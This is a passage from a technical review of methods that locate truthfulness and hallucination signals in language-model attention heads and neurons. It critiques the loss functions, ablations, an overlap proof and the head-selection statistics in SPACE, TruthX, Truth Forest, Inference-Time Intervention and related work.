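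The autoencoder has two encoders. One turns a recording into 1,024 numbers in what they call the truthful space, and the other turns it into 1,024 numbers in a semantic space. A decoder combines the two codes to rebuild the original 4,096 numbers. For a code $s$, a set $S^+$ of codes that should be near it and a set $S^-$ of codes that should be far from it, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathrm{CTR}(s, S^+, S^-) = -\log \frac{\sum_{s' \in S^+} e^{\cos(s, s')/\tau}}{\sum_{s' \in S^+ \cup S^-} e^{\cos(s, s')/\tau}}$$

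Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two codes, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.1. Suppose a code has a cosine of 0.8 with its one like code and 0.6 with its one unlike code. The fraction is $e^8 / (e^8 + e^6)$, or 0.881, and the loss is 0.127.

The loss is still low even though the cosine between unlike codes is positive, at 0.6. This loss depends only on whether like codes are closer together than unlike ones, while the SPACE loss is low only if unlike pairs have negative products. The encoders in TruthX are also small two-layer networks, so they can shift the features as well as weight them.

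In the truthful space, $S^+$ contains the codes from answers with the same truthfulness, and $S^-$ contains the rest. In the semantic space, Zhang and colleagues pull a token's code toward the code of the same token in the opposite answer and push it away from the codes of other tokens in answers of the same truthfulness. This lets the autoencoder store a text's topic separately from its truthfulness. The SPACE loss has no counterpart to the semantic space, so topic and truthfulness share one feature.

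The full training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{ctr}} + L_{\text{edit}}$$

The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the squared error of the rebuilt recording, and $L_{\text{ctr}}$ is the sum of the contrastive losses in the two spaces. The third term, $L_{\text{edit}}$, does use the match between the two answers to a question. To compute it, Zhang and colleagues swap the truthful codes between the recordings of the correct and false answers, keep the semantic codes in place, and run the decoder. Each decoded recording should resemble the original recording from the opposite answer.

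They also limit the recordings to tokens that occur in both answers. In one example, the truthful reply to "Are you a human?" is "No, I'm an AI assistant" and the untruthful one is "Yes, I'm Bob". The word "I'm" appears in both, so a probe that compares the two recordings of "I'm" cannot succeed by recognizing the word. This works only for shared tokens that come after the first difference, because the recordings of earlier tokens are identical in both answers.

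An ablation removes one part of TruthX at a time and measures MC1 on TruthfulQA.

| Version | MC1 |
|---|---|
| Unedited LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 34.64% |
| Full TruthX | 54.22% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 34.64% |
| Without the editing loss | 45.41% |
| Without the semantic space | 43.70% |
| With all tokens, not only shared ones | 41.62% |

Removing the contrastive loss from TruthX eliminates its entire gain. Zhang and colleagues edit the model along the direction from the average false code to the average truthful code, and this direction is apparently not useful without the contrastive loss. The result is good evidence that the loss matters in TruthX. But they did not replace it with another supervised loss, such as logistic regression on the truthful codes. They also edited whole blocks rather than searching for individual heads, so the result does not carry over to the search in SPACE.

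### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses "contrast" in a different sense. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search, contrasts a statement with its negation, without needing labels for which is true.

Burns and colleagues turn each yes-or-no question into two texts. For "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", one text, $x^+$, answers "Yes" and the other, $x^-$, answers "No". They run the model on both texts and record the activations of a whole layer, usually the last, at the last token. They do this for many questions, including some whose right answer is "No".

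The most obvious difference between the two recordings is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" recordings from each "Yes" recording, and does the same for the "No" recordings. Each set contains both true and false statements, so the difference between true and false remains.

The same step would ruin the data for SPACE, whose two sets are the correct answers and the hallucinated answers. Subtracting a separate average from each set would turn the scores 5 and 3 into 0 and 0, so centering has to use one average over all the answers.

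A linear probe with an offset then converts each recording into a probability that the statement is true. The loss for one question has two terms:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Minimizing this term alone could produce a probe that always outputs 0.5, which is useless because it doesn't distinguish a statement from its negation. The confidence term for that probe is 0.25. A probe that always outputs 0 would minimize the confidence term, but its consistency term is 1. A probe that outputs 0.9 for one statement and 0.1 for its negation has a total loss of only 0.01.

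The loss is the same whether the probe outputs 0.9 for the true statement and 0.1 for the false one or the reverse, so this method also leaves the sign undetermined, and there are no labels to settle it. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues use whichever assignment of "true" and "false" gives the higher accuracy. They also propose a way to choose without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other is false, so a sentence that joins them with "and" must be false. Whichever group that sentence falls into is the false one, provided the model handles conjunctions correctly.

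The probes were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same kind of activations reached 83.7%. Choosing the answer with the higher output probability, after adjusting for the model's bias toward one answer, reached 67.2%. Training without labels therefore lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, a large drop when labels are available, as they are for TruthfulQA.

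Burns and colleagues also tried the subtraction that SPACE omits. They subtracted the centered "No" recording from the centered "Yes" recording for each question and looked for the direction along which these differences vary most. This reached 70.1% accuracy, about one percentage point below the full loss, so most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast between matched texts rather than the choice of loss.

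Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check whether a probe accepts both a statement and its negation, which the loss does not rule out. The two loss terms compare "Yes" and "No" for one statement, but they never compare the statement with its negation. Suppose a probe outputs 0.85 for "Cats are mammals. Yes" and 0.15 for "Cats are mammals. No", then 0.88 for "Cats are not mammals. Yes" and 0.12 for "Cats are not mammals. No". Each pair adds up to 1 and the average loss is only 0.018, even though the probe has accepted both statements.

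Their contradiction index measures this as the chance of agreeing with both statements or rejecting both. For the cat example it is

$$0.85 \times 0.88 + 0.15 \times 0.12 = 0.766$$

They trained such probes on 16 language models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, using matched harmful and safe statements instead of general facts. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This lowered the consistency scores of the models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, as expected if those scores depended on the negation. Critics doubt that the method finds beliefs, because other prominent features can also satisfy both terms of the original loss.

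### Several probes on one head

SPACE takes another idea from Chen and colleagues, who train several probes on each head because correct and hallucinated answers may differ in more than one way. A head's output might shift in one direction for myths about health and in another for confused place names. A single probe can only learn a compromise between the two directions, while two probes could learn one each.

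Training several probes on the same data does not produce this result without an extra constraint, because logistic regression has one best direction for a given head and every probe would converge to it. The SPACE loss does not discourage identical probes either. If $f(x)$ lists the weighted sums from two identical probes, the inner product is twice that of one probe, which a single probe with larger weights could match.

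Chen and colleagues therefore add a term that is lowest when the probes are at right angles to each other:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{j < i} \left| \langle \theta_i, \theta_j \rangle \right|$$

The sum runs over every pair of probes on the head.

Chen and colleagues train the probes one after another. The first uses the direction that best separates the answers, and each later probe is constrained to the remaining directions, so later probes are less accurate. Fewer probes were effective when this constraint was stronger.

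The main experiments used three probes per head and edited 48 heads. Each head was still edited along a single direction, the sum of its three probe directions with weights $e^{-1}$, $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-3}$, or about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. If the three directions have unit length and are at right angles, the sum is only about 21 degrees from the first one, so the other two probes change the edit only a little.

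The extra probes have no effect on which heads Truth Forest selects. Chen and colleagues rank the heads by their first probe alone, which is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, since it has no earlier probes to be at right angles to. Ranking by the second probe would have given a rather different list. The two lists shared about 60% of their top 48 heads when Chen and colleagues recorded the last token, and 52% when they recorded a random token of the answer.

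The other half of Truth Forest is Random Peek, which cuts each answer off at a random point and records the last remaining token, so the probes train on positions throughout the answer. This changed which heads were selected even more than switching probes did. Of the top 48 heads for the last token, only 19 were also in the top 48 for random tokens. That is well above the roughly two of 1,024 heads that would be in both lists by chance, but most of the list still depends on which position in the answer is recorded.

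Random tokens also account for most of the improvement in the answers. The True\*Info of LLaMA-7B was 29.6% without editing. It rose to 36.7% with several probes per head, to 49.7% with random tokens alone, and to 50.2% with both. Adding several probes per head to random tokens therefore raised the score by half a point, or about four questions out of 817. In a separate test, the score rose from 37.2% with one direction to 41.1% with three, then fell to 37.5% with six.

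Several probes may still help describe what a head contains. Chen and colleagues compared five probes on one head in layer 22 and found that the closer the angle between two probes was to 90 degrees, the fewer correct answers both recognized. They take this as a sign that the probes capture complementary features. They may, but two imperfect probes with unrelated directions would recognize different answers anyway. Ruling this out would require a comparison with random directions.

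### The orthogonality term in SPACE

Wang and colleagues also want probes at right angles, and they cite Truth Forest as the reason for using more than one. But they replace the absolute value with a sigmoid:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{j < i} \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta_i, \theta_j \rangle)$$

The sigmoid rises steadily from 0 to 1, so this term has no minimum where the probes are at a right angle. For two probes of unit length, the term compares with two alternatives as follows.

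| Angle | Inner product | Sigmoid (SPACE) | Absolute value (Truth Forest) | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |

The SPACE term, as printed, keeps falling as the angle between the probes increases past 90 degrees, and is lowest when they point in opposite directions. Making opposite probes longer lowers it further. For example, two opposite probes of length 3 have an inner product of −9, and the sigmoid of −9 is about 0.0001.

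This mistake would do less harm with logistic regression. A probe pointing opposite to a good one would get nearly every answer wrong, so the high classification loss would steer training away from it. The pair loss is the same for $\theta$ and $-\theta$, so it does not penalize the reversal. Two opposite probes contain the same information about a head. In SPACE, they have the same contrastive loss as two identical probes and a lower orthogonality loss than two probes at right angles.

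A head's three probes can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. The term is then 3 × 0.38, or about 1.13, compared with 1.5 for three probes at right angles. But each probe in the plane is a combination of the other two, so the three cover only two directions, which is the sort of redundancy the term was meant to prevent.

A squared inner product would enforce what Wang and colleagues describe:

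$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{j < i} \langle \theta_i, \theta_j \rangle^2$$

It is zero only when two probes are at a right angle, and it has the same value for identical and opposite probes. One would also fix the length of each $\theta_i$ at 1, so that a probe could not lower the term just by shrinking. Taking the absolute value inside the sigmoid would work too, since the minimum would then be 0.5, reached at a right angle. That change is so small that a misprint is quite possible, and the code may contain a version that works.

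### The adaptive weight

The total loss adds the two terms together:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{ctr}} + \lambda_t L_{\text{orth}}$$

Chen and colleagues keep the corresponding weight fixed at 0.05. Wang and colleagues let it change during training, according to the size of the slope of the orthogonality term:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 \left(1 + p\, \frac{g_i^2}{g_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the norm of the gradient for probe $i$, $g_{\max}$ is the largest such norm across all probes, and $p$ is a fixed scaling factor, not a probability. The weight is meant to be larger when the probes are far from the desired arrangement and smaller when they are close to it. The fraction is never negative, so the weight can fall to $\lambda_0$ but no lower.

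Squaring only the numerator makes the weight depend on the scale of the slopes. If one probe has a slope of 0.2 and the largest slope is 0.4, the fraction is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. If both slopes double, it becomes 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, although their ratio is unchanged. With both parts squared, the fraction would be 0.25 in either case.

A larger problem is that the sigmoid is steepest at zero, where the probes are at right angles. For two unit probes with $\lambda_0 = p = 1$, the weight is 1.25 at a right angle and about 1.20 when the probes are identical. The push separating the probes is therefore strongest when they are already at right angles, as they should be, and it moves them past that point. With a squared inner product, the weight would be 3 for identical probes and would approach 1 as they neared a right angle, which matches the preprint's description.

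### What the ablation isolates

Wang and colleagues tested the two losses by removing both at once. SPACE performed worse, according to a bar chart without printed values, and they concluded that both losses are indispensable.

Removing both loss terms at once cannot show that each one helps. The drop might come entirely from removing the contrastive loss, while the orthogonality term does nothing or even some harm. These two terms also make up the whole loss, so removing them leaves nothing to train the probes with, and Wang and colleagues do not say what they used instead. If they left the probes at their random starting values, the experiment shows only the expected result that trained probes select better heads than untrained ones.

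The SPACE paper compares the full method with that of Li and colleagues, which selects heads by logistic regression. But SPACE also selects heads for two tasks at once and uses a second contrastive loss to compute the direction of its edits, so the comparison does not show whether the probes account for any improvement.

Neither the SPACE preprint nor the papers on TruthX, Truth Forest and Contrast-Consistent Search compare a contrastive loss with logistic regression for finding heads. The experiment would take little compute. A researcher would record each head once, train both kinds of probe on the same answers, and compare their accuracy on new questions and the overlap between their top heads. The researcher would have to record the same token for both, because the choice of token changed the selection so much in Truth Forest, and train the contrastive probes from several random starts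 to measure how much they vary from run to run.

If $f$ is a weighted sum and the activations are centered, the contrastive loss and logistic regression would probably produce similar lists of heads, because both losses favor a direction that separates correct answers from hallucinated ones. If the contrastive probes lack an offset, the lists are most likely to differ on heads whose average score is far from zero, and logistic regression would be more reliable for those heads.

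## Ranking the heads and choosing which to keep

Once every head has a probe, a researcher has 1,024 probe accuracies and must decide which heads to keep. SPACE's method for choosing them comes mostly from Inference-Time Intervention, which Li and colleagues published in June 2023.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues worked with the first LLaMA-7B, which also has 32 layers of 32 heads. They trained a logistic probe for each head on four fifths of their TruthfulQA answers and tested it on the remaining fifth. Many of the probes did no better than chance. The best, for head 18 in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the held-out answers correctly. A single probe on the outputs of all the heads together was only slightly more accurate, at 84.4%, though it used 131,072 numbers instead of 128.

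They then ranked the heads by held-out accuracy and kept the top $K$. While the model writes an answer, the method shifts the output of each of these heads at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a unit vector pointing from false answers toward true ones, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 15$, the head's output moves 3 units along $\theta$. The other heads stay as they are.

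Li and colleagues chose $K$ and $\alpha$ by trying a range of values on 81 questions. True\*Info rose with the strength of the shift and then fell, because a strongly shifted model too often answers "I have no comment." They settled on $K = 48$, which is under 5% of the heads, and $\alpha = 15$.

Li et al.'s best-known result in "Inference-Time Intervention" is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its score on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract calls this truthfulness, but the figures are True\*Info; the share of truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. They found the heads and directions on half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The 81 questions used to set $K$ and $\alpha$ were also in the test, but tuning two numbers on a tenth of the questions is unlikely to explain a doubling of the score.

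The result is now mostly of historical interest. Even in 2023, putting sample answers in the prompt worked better on plain LLaMA-7B than the intervention did with a similar amount of data (49.5% True\*Info against 43.5%). Wang and colleagues found that the intervention raised True\*Info on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat by only 2.3 points, to 59.9%. The search procedure has remained more useful than the scores, and Truth Forest uses it with the same $K$.

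Li and colleagues tested whether selecting heads helps by comparing the top 48 heads with two alternatives on LLaMA-7B, using the best strength they found for each.

| What they shifted | True\*Info | Truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| All 1,024 heads | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| The 6,144 single coordinates with the largest probe weights | 39.2% | 55.3% |
| The top 48 heads | 42.3% | 45.1% |

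The second alternative edits 6,144 numbers, as many as the top 48 heads contain (48 × 128), but these are spread across the whole model. It made the answers more truthful but less informative, and it badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The comparison supports editing a few whole heads, but it is weaker evidence for editing these particular 48, because none of the alternatives is a random set of 48 heads.

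The weights of a good probe also worked poorly as the direction of the shift. Moving the selected heads along their probes' weights gave a True\*Info of 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for moving them along the line from the average false answer to the average true one and 31.2% for a random direction. The probe weights give the direction that best separates true answers from false ones, which is not necessarily the direction that changes what the model writes.

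### Keeping the heads that two rankings share

SPACE produces two rankings of the heads, one for factuality and one for faithfulness. Wang and colleagues take the top $k$ heads from each list and keep those that are in both:

$$S = \mathrm{Top}_k(\text{factuality}) \cap \mathrm{Top}_k(\text{faithfulness})$$

The rule therefore keeps a head only if the worse of its two ranks is $k$ or better. With $k = 48$, it keeps a head that ranks 40th for factuality and 45th for faithfulness but drops one that ranks 1st and 49th. It favors heads that are fairly good at both tasks over heads that are excellent at only one.

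Wang and colleagues do not define the ranking score in their preprint. It is presumably probe accuracy, which they plot for each head. They also do not report $k$ or the number of heads left after the intersection. The second number matters because it can be anything from zero to $k$. If the two rankings were unrelated, two lists of 48 would share about 48 × 48 / 1,024 = 2.25 heads. An overlap of three would therefore be no evidence that the tasks rely on some of the same heads, while an overlap of 20 would be strong evidence that they do, or at least that the two sets of answer pairs differ in similar ways.

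Their ablation replaces the intersection with the union, which keeps every head on either list. Performance fell substantially, and they conclude that strict selection is necessary. But if two lists of 48 heads share 12, the union has 84, so the model gets seven times as many edits as with the intersection. Unless the editing strength was retuned, the drop could come from too much editing rather than from editing the wrong heads. A fairer test would compare the 12 shared heads with the top 12 for factuality, the top 12 for faithfulness, and the 12 with the best average accuracy.

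The preprint's test of $k$ makes this worry more serious. Wang and colleagues found that performance suffered when $k$ was too small, which they attribute to missing relevant heads, or too large, which they attribute to adding irrelevant ones. So the number of heads matters even under the intersection rule. They mention no separate data for choosing $k$. If they picked the best value on the evaluation questions, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

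The two tasks can also share a head without sharing a direction within it. Suppose that correct answers raise the first of a head's 128 numbers on factuality questions and lower it on faithfulness questions. Both probes would do very well, so the head would pass the intersection test. But any shift of that number that helped with one task would hurt the other, which is the trade-off SPACE was built to avoid. One could check for this by comparing the two probes' directions within each shared head, or by training a probe on one task and testing it on the other.

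### The proof that the two regions overlap

Wang and colleagues justify the search for shared heads with a proof that the factual and faithful regions of activation space must overlap. They call the regions subspaces but define them as two sets of points, $F_{\text{fact}}$ and $F_{\text{faith}}$. Both sets are nonempty, closed (they include their boundaries) and convex (a straight line between two points in the set stays in the set). The proof then adds an assumption about mixtures. For every $v$ in $F_{\text{fact}}$, every $u$ in $F_{\text{faith}}$, and every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,

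$$\lambda v + (1 - \lambda) u \;\in\; F_{\text{fact}} \cap F_{\text{faith}}$$

When $\lambda = 1$, the mixture is $v$, so $v$ is in both sets and the sets overlap. The assumption therefore already contains the conclusion.

It even implies that the two sets are identical, since setting $\lambda = 1$ makes every factual point faithful and setting $\lambda = 0$ makes every faithful point factual. This contradicts the premise of SPACE that the sets are distinct but overlapping regions. Leaving out the endpoints would not repair the proof. The midpoint of $v$ and $u$ would still be in both sets by assumption, and the mixture gets arbitrarily close to $v$ as $\lambda$ approaches 1, so a closed set that contains all the mixtures must also contain $v$.

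Without the assumption, the conclusion can be false. Suppose that activations are single numbers, the factual set runs from 2 to 3, and the faithful set runs from 5 to 6. Both sets are nonempty, closed and convex, but they don't intersect. The midpoint between 3 and 5 is 4, which is in neither set.

The printed argument also has a smaller error. It supposes that the sets do not overlap and separates them with a plane, with the factual points at or below some level $\gamma$ and the faithful points above it. It then shows that a mixture lies lower than $u$ and treats this as a contradiction, because the mixture should be faithful. But a point can be lower than $u$ and still above $\gamma$. For example, if $v$ is at −1, $u$ is at 2, and $\gamma$ is 0, a mixture with $\lambda = 0.1$ is at 1.7. The contradiction is instead that 1.7 is too high for a factual point. This is easy to fix, but the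 fixed proof would rest on the same assumption.

The usual linear algebra sense of "subspace" does not help either. Any two linear subspaces share the zero vector, but subspaces of dimensions $a$ and $b$ in a $d$-dimensional space must share a direction only if $a + b > d$. A head has 128 dimensions, so two three-dimensional subspaces could easily have no direction in common.

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether factuality and faithfulness share heads. Wang and colleagues provide relevant evidence by reporting that some heads have high probe accuracy on both datasets. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on TruthfulQA and plotted its activations in two dimensions. As training went on, the activations for factuality and faithfulness texts separated in more of the plots. This result is hard to interpret. Questions about discourse relations are very different from questions about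 popular myths, and the activations might separate for that reason alone.

### The best of 1,024 useless heads

A search over many heads will always find a best one, even if no head contains any information. How good would it look?

Suppose a researcher trains the probes on half of SPACE's roughly 163 training questions and holds out 80, with one correct and one hallucinated answer each. That leaves 160 balanced examples for the ranking. If a head is useless, its probe is guessing, and the number of correct guesses has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of

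$$\sqrt{160 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 6.3$$

The largest of 1,024 independent draws from such a distribution is, on average, about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. That is 80 + 3.25 × 6.3, or about 100.5 correct answers out of 160, so the best head would have an accuracy of about 63% by chance alone.

The top 48 heads would average about 58%, and the lowest-ranked of them would still score almost 57%. On new answers, all 48 would be expected to fall back to 50%.

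Real heads are not independent, because they all process the same answers and many have similar outputs. A real search therefore has fewer than 1,024 independent chances for a useless head to score well by luck, and the best useless head would probably score a little below 63%. Noise also affects the ranking of informative heads. If one head has a true accuracy of 70% and another 67%, the worse one will score higher more than a quarter of the time with 160 independent examples each. A cutoff at rank 48 is therefore partly arbitrary even when most of the heads near it are useful.

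More held-out data quickly reduces this problem. Li and colleagues first ranked the heads on about 1,184 held-out answers, enough that the best of 1,024 heads guessing at random would score only about 55%. Their best head scored 83.3%, well above both that and the 56% from always answering "false". That score may still be inflated because they split the answers at random. A held-out answer usually had other answers to the same question in the training data, and in TruthfulQA these are often rewordings of one another. Splitting by question would remove that advantage.

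The intersection rule helps SPACE exclude heads that rank high by chance. If the two rankings use separate data, a useless head in the top 48 for factuality has only a 4.7% chance of also being in the top 48 for faithfulness. But the rule doesn't exclude heads that respond to an irrelevant difference shared by both datasets. For example, if hallucinated answers tended to be longer in both, heads that track length would rank high on both lists.

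A fresh test set would show how much of a selected head's accuracy is real. The researcher trains the probes on one set of questions, ranks the heads on a second, and reports the chosen heads' accuracy on a third. A head that scored 63% purely by luck would drop to around 50%. With 160 fresh answers, the standard error is about 4 points, so the drop would usually be visible. The test set would not reveal good heads that the ranking missed.

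Shuffling the labels shows how well the whole search does when there is nothing to find. The researcher randomly swaps "correct" and "hallucinated" within each pair, retrains all 1,024 probes, and notes the best accuracy. Repeating this several hundred times gives the range of best scores that luck produces. The test takes little compute because it reuses the same recordings, and it doesn't assume that heads are independent because shuffling the labels preserves the similarities between them. In the idealized case above, the best head would reach 66% in only about one shuffled run in twenty. A best score of 75% with the real labels would clearly be more than luck, but the head could still be detecting length or fame rather than factuality.

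### Whether the same heads turn up again

If a few heads are responsible for factuality, a search should find the same heads when the questions change. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) tested this on four datasets: TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, all tuned to follow instructions.

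The method looks at where a head attends and ignores what it outputs. For a token with $T$ tokens to attend to, it measures how far the attention weights $a_j$ are from being equal:

$$D = \log T + \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j \log a_j$$

This measure is zero when the head spreads its attention evenly and $\log T$ when all of its attention goes to one token. Averaging it over the answer gives one number per head. A logistic regression then uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is correct. A penalty pushes most of the regression's weights to zero, and the heads with nonzero weights are selected.

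The probes worked, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.95, but the selected heads varied a lot. No head was selected on all four datasets. Of the roughly 70 heads that van Dijk lists, nine appear for more than one dataset, and only one, head 2 in layer 31 of Mistral, appears for three. Even within a dataset, many heads appeared in only six or seven of ten runs with different random seeds. No combination of layer and head number was selected in all three models.

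These results probably understate how often useful heads recur. As with neurons, a probe that keeps only a few units selects more or less arbitrarily among near-duplicates, so a head can be predictive even if it isn't on the list. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest weights in a test with Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.872, so evidently many other heads could substitute for them.

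The comparison across models has limited value because it matches heads by number, and head numbers are arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 18 in a layer, along with all their weights, would not change the model's behavior. Two separately trained models could therefore have heads that do the same job under different numbers, and the comparison would miss them.

Fine-tuning does preserve the numbers, so comparisons within a model family are more meaningful. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which are built on Vicuna and can also process images. They also compared Qwen2.5 with two of its descendants. Each example had a context (a passage or an image), a question, and an answer that was either right or hallucinated. They trained a linear probe for each head and used its average held-out accuracy as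 the head's score.

Heads with high scores in a base model also tended to have high scores in its descendants. The correlations were about 0.77 to 0.98 when the probes used the same or closely matched data. When the base model and the descendant had different datasets, the correlations for the Vicuna family were 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B, they were only 0.04 to 0.08.

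The likely explanation is that fine-tuning barely changes the attention weights. Choi and colleagues measured an average difference of about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. They add that the best heads are in the layers that change least, since 16 of the top 20 in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10 to 31. This is weaker evidence, because those layers contain 69% of all the heads, so chance alone would put about 14 of the 20 there.

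The inherited units may also not be heads. Choi and colleagues record the activations after $W_O$ and then cut them into head-sized slices, each of which mixes the outputs of different heads. These slices do persist, since a descendant with nearly the same $W_O$ mixes its heads in nearly the same way, but this does not establish that the individual heads do.

The two studies are compatible even apart from this problem. One compares short lists of selected heads, and the other correlates the scores of all the heads, which is a much weaker test of agreement. If two sets of 1,024 normally distributed scores had a correlation of 0.6, their top 48 heads would have only about 14 in common, compared with about two expected by chance. Very few heads would appear on four such lists. The studies also measure different things (attention patterns and activations), and a head can attend to the same tokens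 for two answers while its output differs.

Unrelated models may still have something in common despite the near-zero correlations with Mistral. Choi and colleagues rotated Vicuna's probe weights to match Mistral's as closely as possible, then tested the rotated probes on Mistral. The correlation between the resulting scores and Mistral's own rose from 0.10 to 0.31. They conclude that the two families partly share this information but represent it differently. That may be right, but they computed the rotation from Mistral's own trained probes, so some of the increase could come from the fitting. Repeating the procedure with Vicuna's heads in random order would show how much of it does.

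In a third study, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) found much more consistent heads. They pick the head in each layer that attends most strongly to the previous token, and they report that this attention tends to drop when the model writes something false. In Llama-3.1 8B, the most frequently chosen head was the same for translation and conversational question answering in 11 of the 13 layers they list. But the selection uses no correctness labels, and certain heads consistently attend to the previous token whatever the topic, so it is not surprising that the same ones recur. This doesn't show that a search for the heads that best separate correct answers from false ones would be equally stable.

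Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, go further and drop the fixed list. They argue that a list based on average accuracy can leave out the best heads for a particular question, so they select 48 heads anew each time. For each training question, they score a head by the distance between its average activations for true and false answers, relative to the spread within each group:

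$$s = \frac{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert^2}{\sigma^+ + \sigma^-}$$

$\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two averages, and $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ are the variances. The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A small model learns to predict these scores from a head's activations, so it can choose heads for new questions without using any answers.

TruthfulQA has three or four answers on each side, so the averages will differ somewhat even for a useless head, and the scores for a single question are very noisy. The trained model can average out some of that noise over many questions. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the full method raised True\*Info from 62.0% to 85.1%. But it also learns a separate editing direction for each question, so the increase cannot be credited to the choice of heads alone.

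## How single neurons have been linked to truth and hallucination

Every search described so far identifies attention heads, each of which outputs 128 numbers. Two studies from 2025 instead tried to link truth and hallucination to single neurons. Their results are not a more detailed description of the heads that SPACE selects, because a head can separate correct answers from hallucinated ones very well even if none of its 128 coordinates can do so alone.

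### Why a selected head is not a selected neuron

Suppose that each coordinate of a head's output is 0.2 standard deviations higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones, and that the coordinates are independent and normally distributed. One coordinate alone then has an AUROC of 0.556, barely better than chance, while a probe that sums all 128 coordinates has an AUROC of 0.945.

Some rotations leave the model's output unchanged, and one of them aligns the first coordinate with this sum. After that rotation, the first coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.945, and the other 127 are at 0.5. A researcher who searched single coordinates would find almost no signal before the rotation and a strong "truth neuron" after it.

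Rotations are only some of the possible rewrites. According to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), one can multiply a head's value weights by any invertible matrix and its output weights by the inverse, which also allows stretching and skewing. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any quantity that changes under such a rewrite is a property of the parameters, not of the model. By that standard, the activation of a single coordinate in a head, such as the 57th, is a property of the parameters.

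Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* using the term "privileged basis", meaning a set of coordinates that the architecture encourages features to line up with. They find one only in the tokens, attention patterns and feed-forward activations.

Feed-forward neurons are therefore better candidates, but their scale is still arbitrary. In LLaMA-2-7B, doubling the weights that compute $u_j$ and halving neuron $j$'s output vector would double the activation $z_j$ without changing the model's behavior. Because the raw activation depends on this choice of scale, a search over neurons should measure how much each neuron adds to the residual stream.

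### How the search for H-Neurons works

Gao and colleagues measured neurons this way in *H-Neurons* (December 2025). They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer.

This filter is strict. A question that the model gets right half the time has about a 0.2% chance of passing, and one that it gets right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance. The filter keeps the clearest cases, but the correct and hallucinated answers then come from different questions. The hallucinated answers presumably come from more obscure questions, so a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could be mistaken for a hallucination neuron. Pairing correct and hallucinated answers to the same question would have removed this difference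 in obscurity.

Next, they had GPT-4o mark the tokens that contain the answer itself and measured each neuron's contribution at every token $t$:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\, w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

Here $w_j$ is the neuron's output vector and $h_t$ is the total output of the feed-forward block. If a neuron has an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 1.2, it contributes a vector of length 0.6. If the block's total output has length 30, the neuron's score is 0.02. Doubling $z_j$ and halving $w_j$ leaves the neuron's contribution, and therefore its score, unchanged.

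Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, invented CETT ("cumulative errors of tail truncation") to find out how many weak neurons a model could skip to save computation. They added up all the neuron outputs below a chosen size and divided the length of the sum by the length of the block's output. Skipping about 70% of the neurons in LLaMA-2-7B gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by about 1%. Gao and colleagues applied the same ratio to one neuron at a time, although the name makes little sense for a single neuron.

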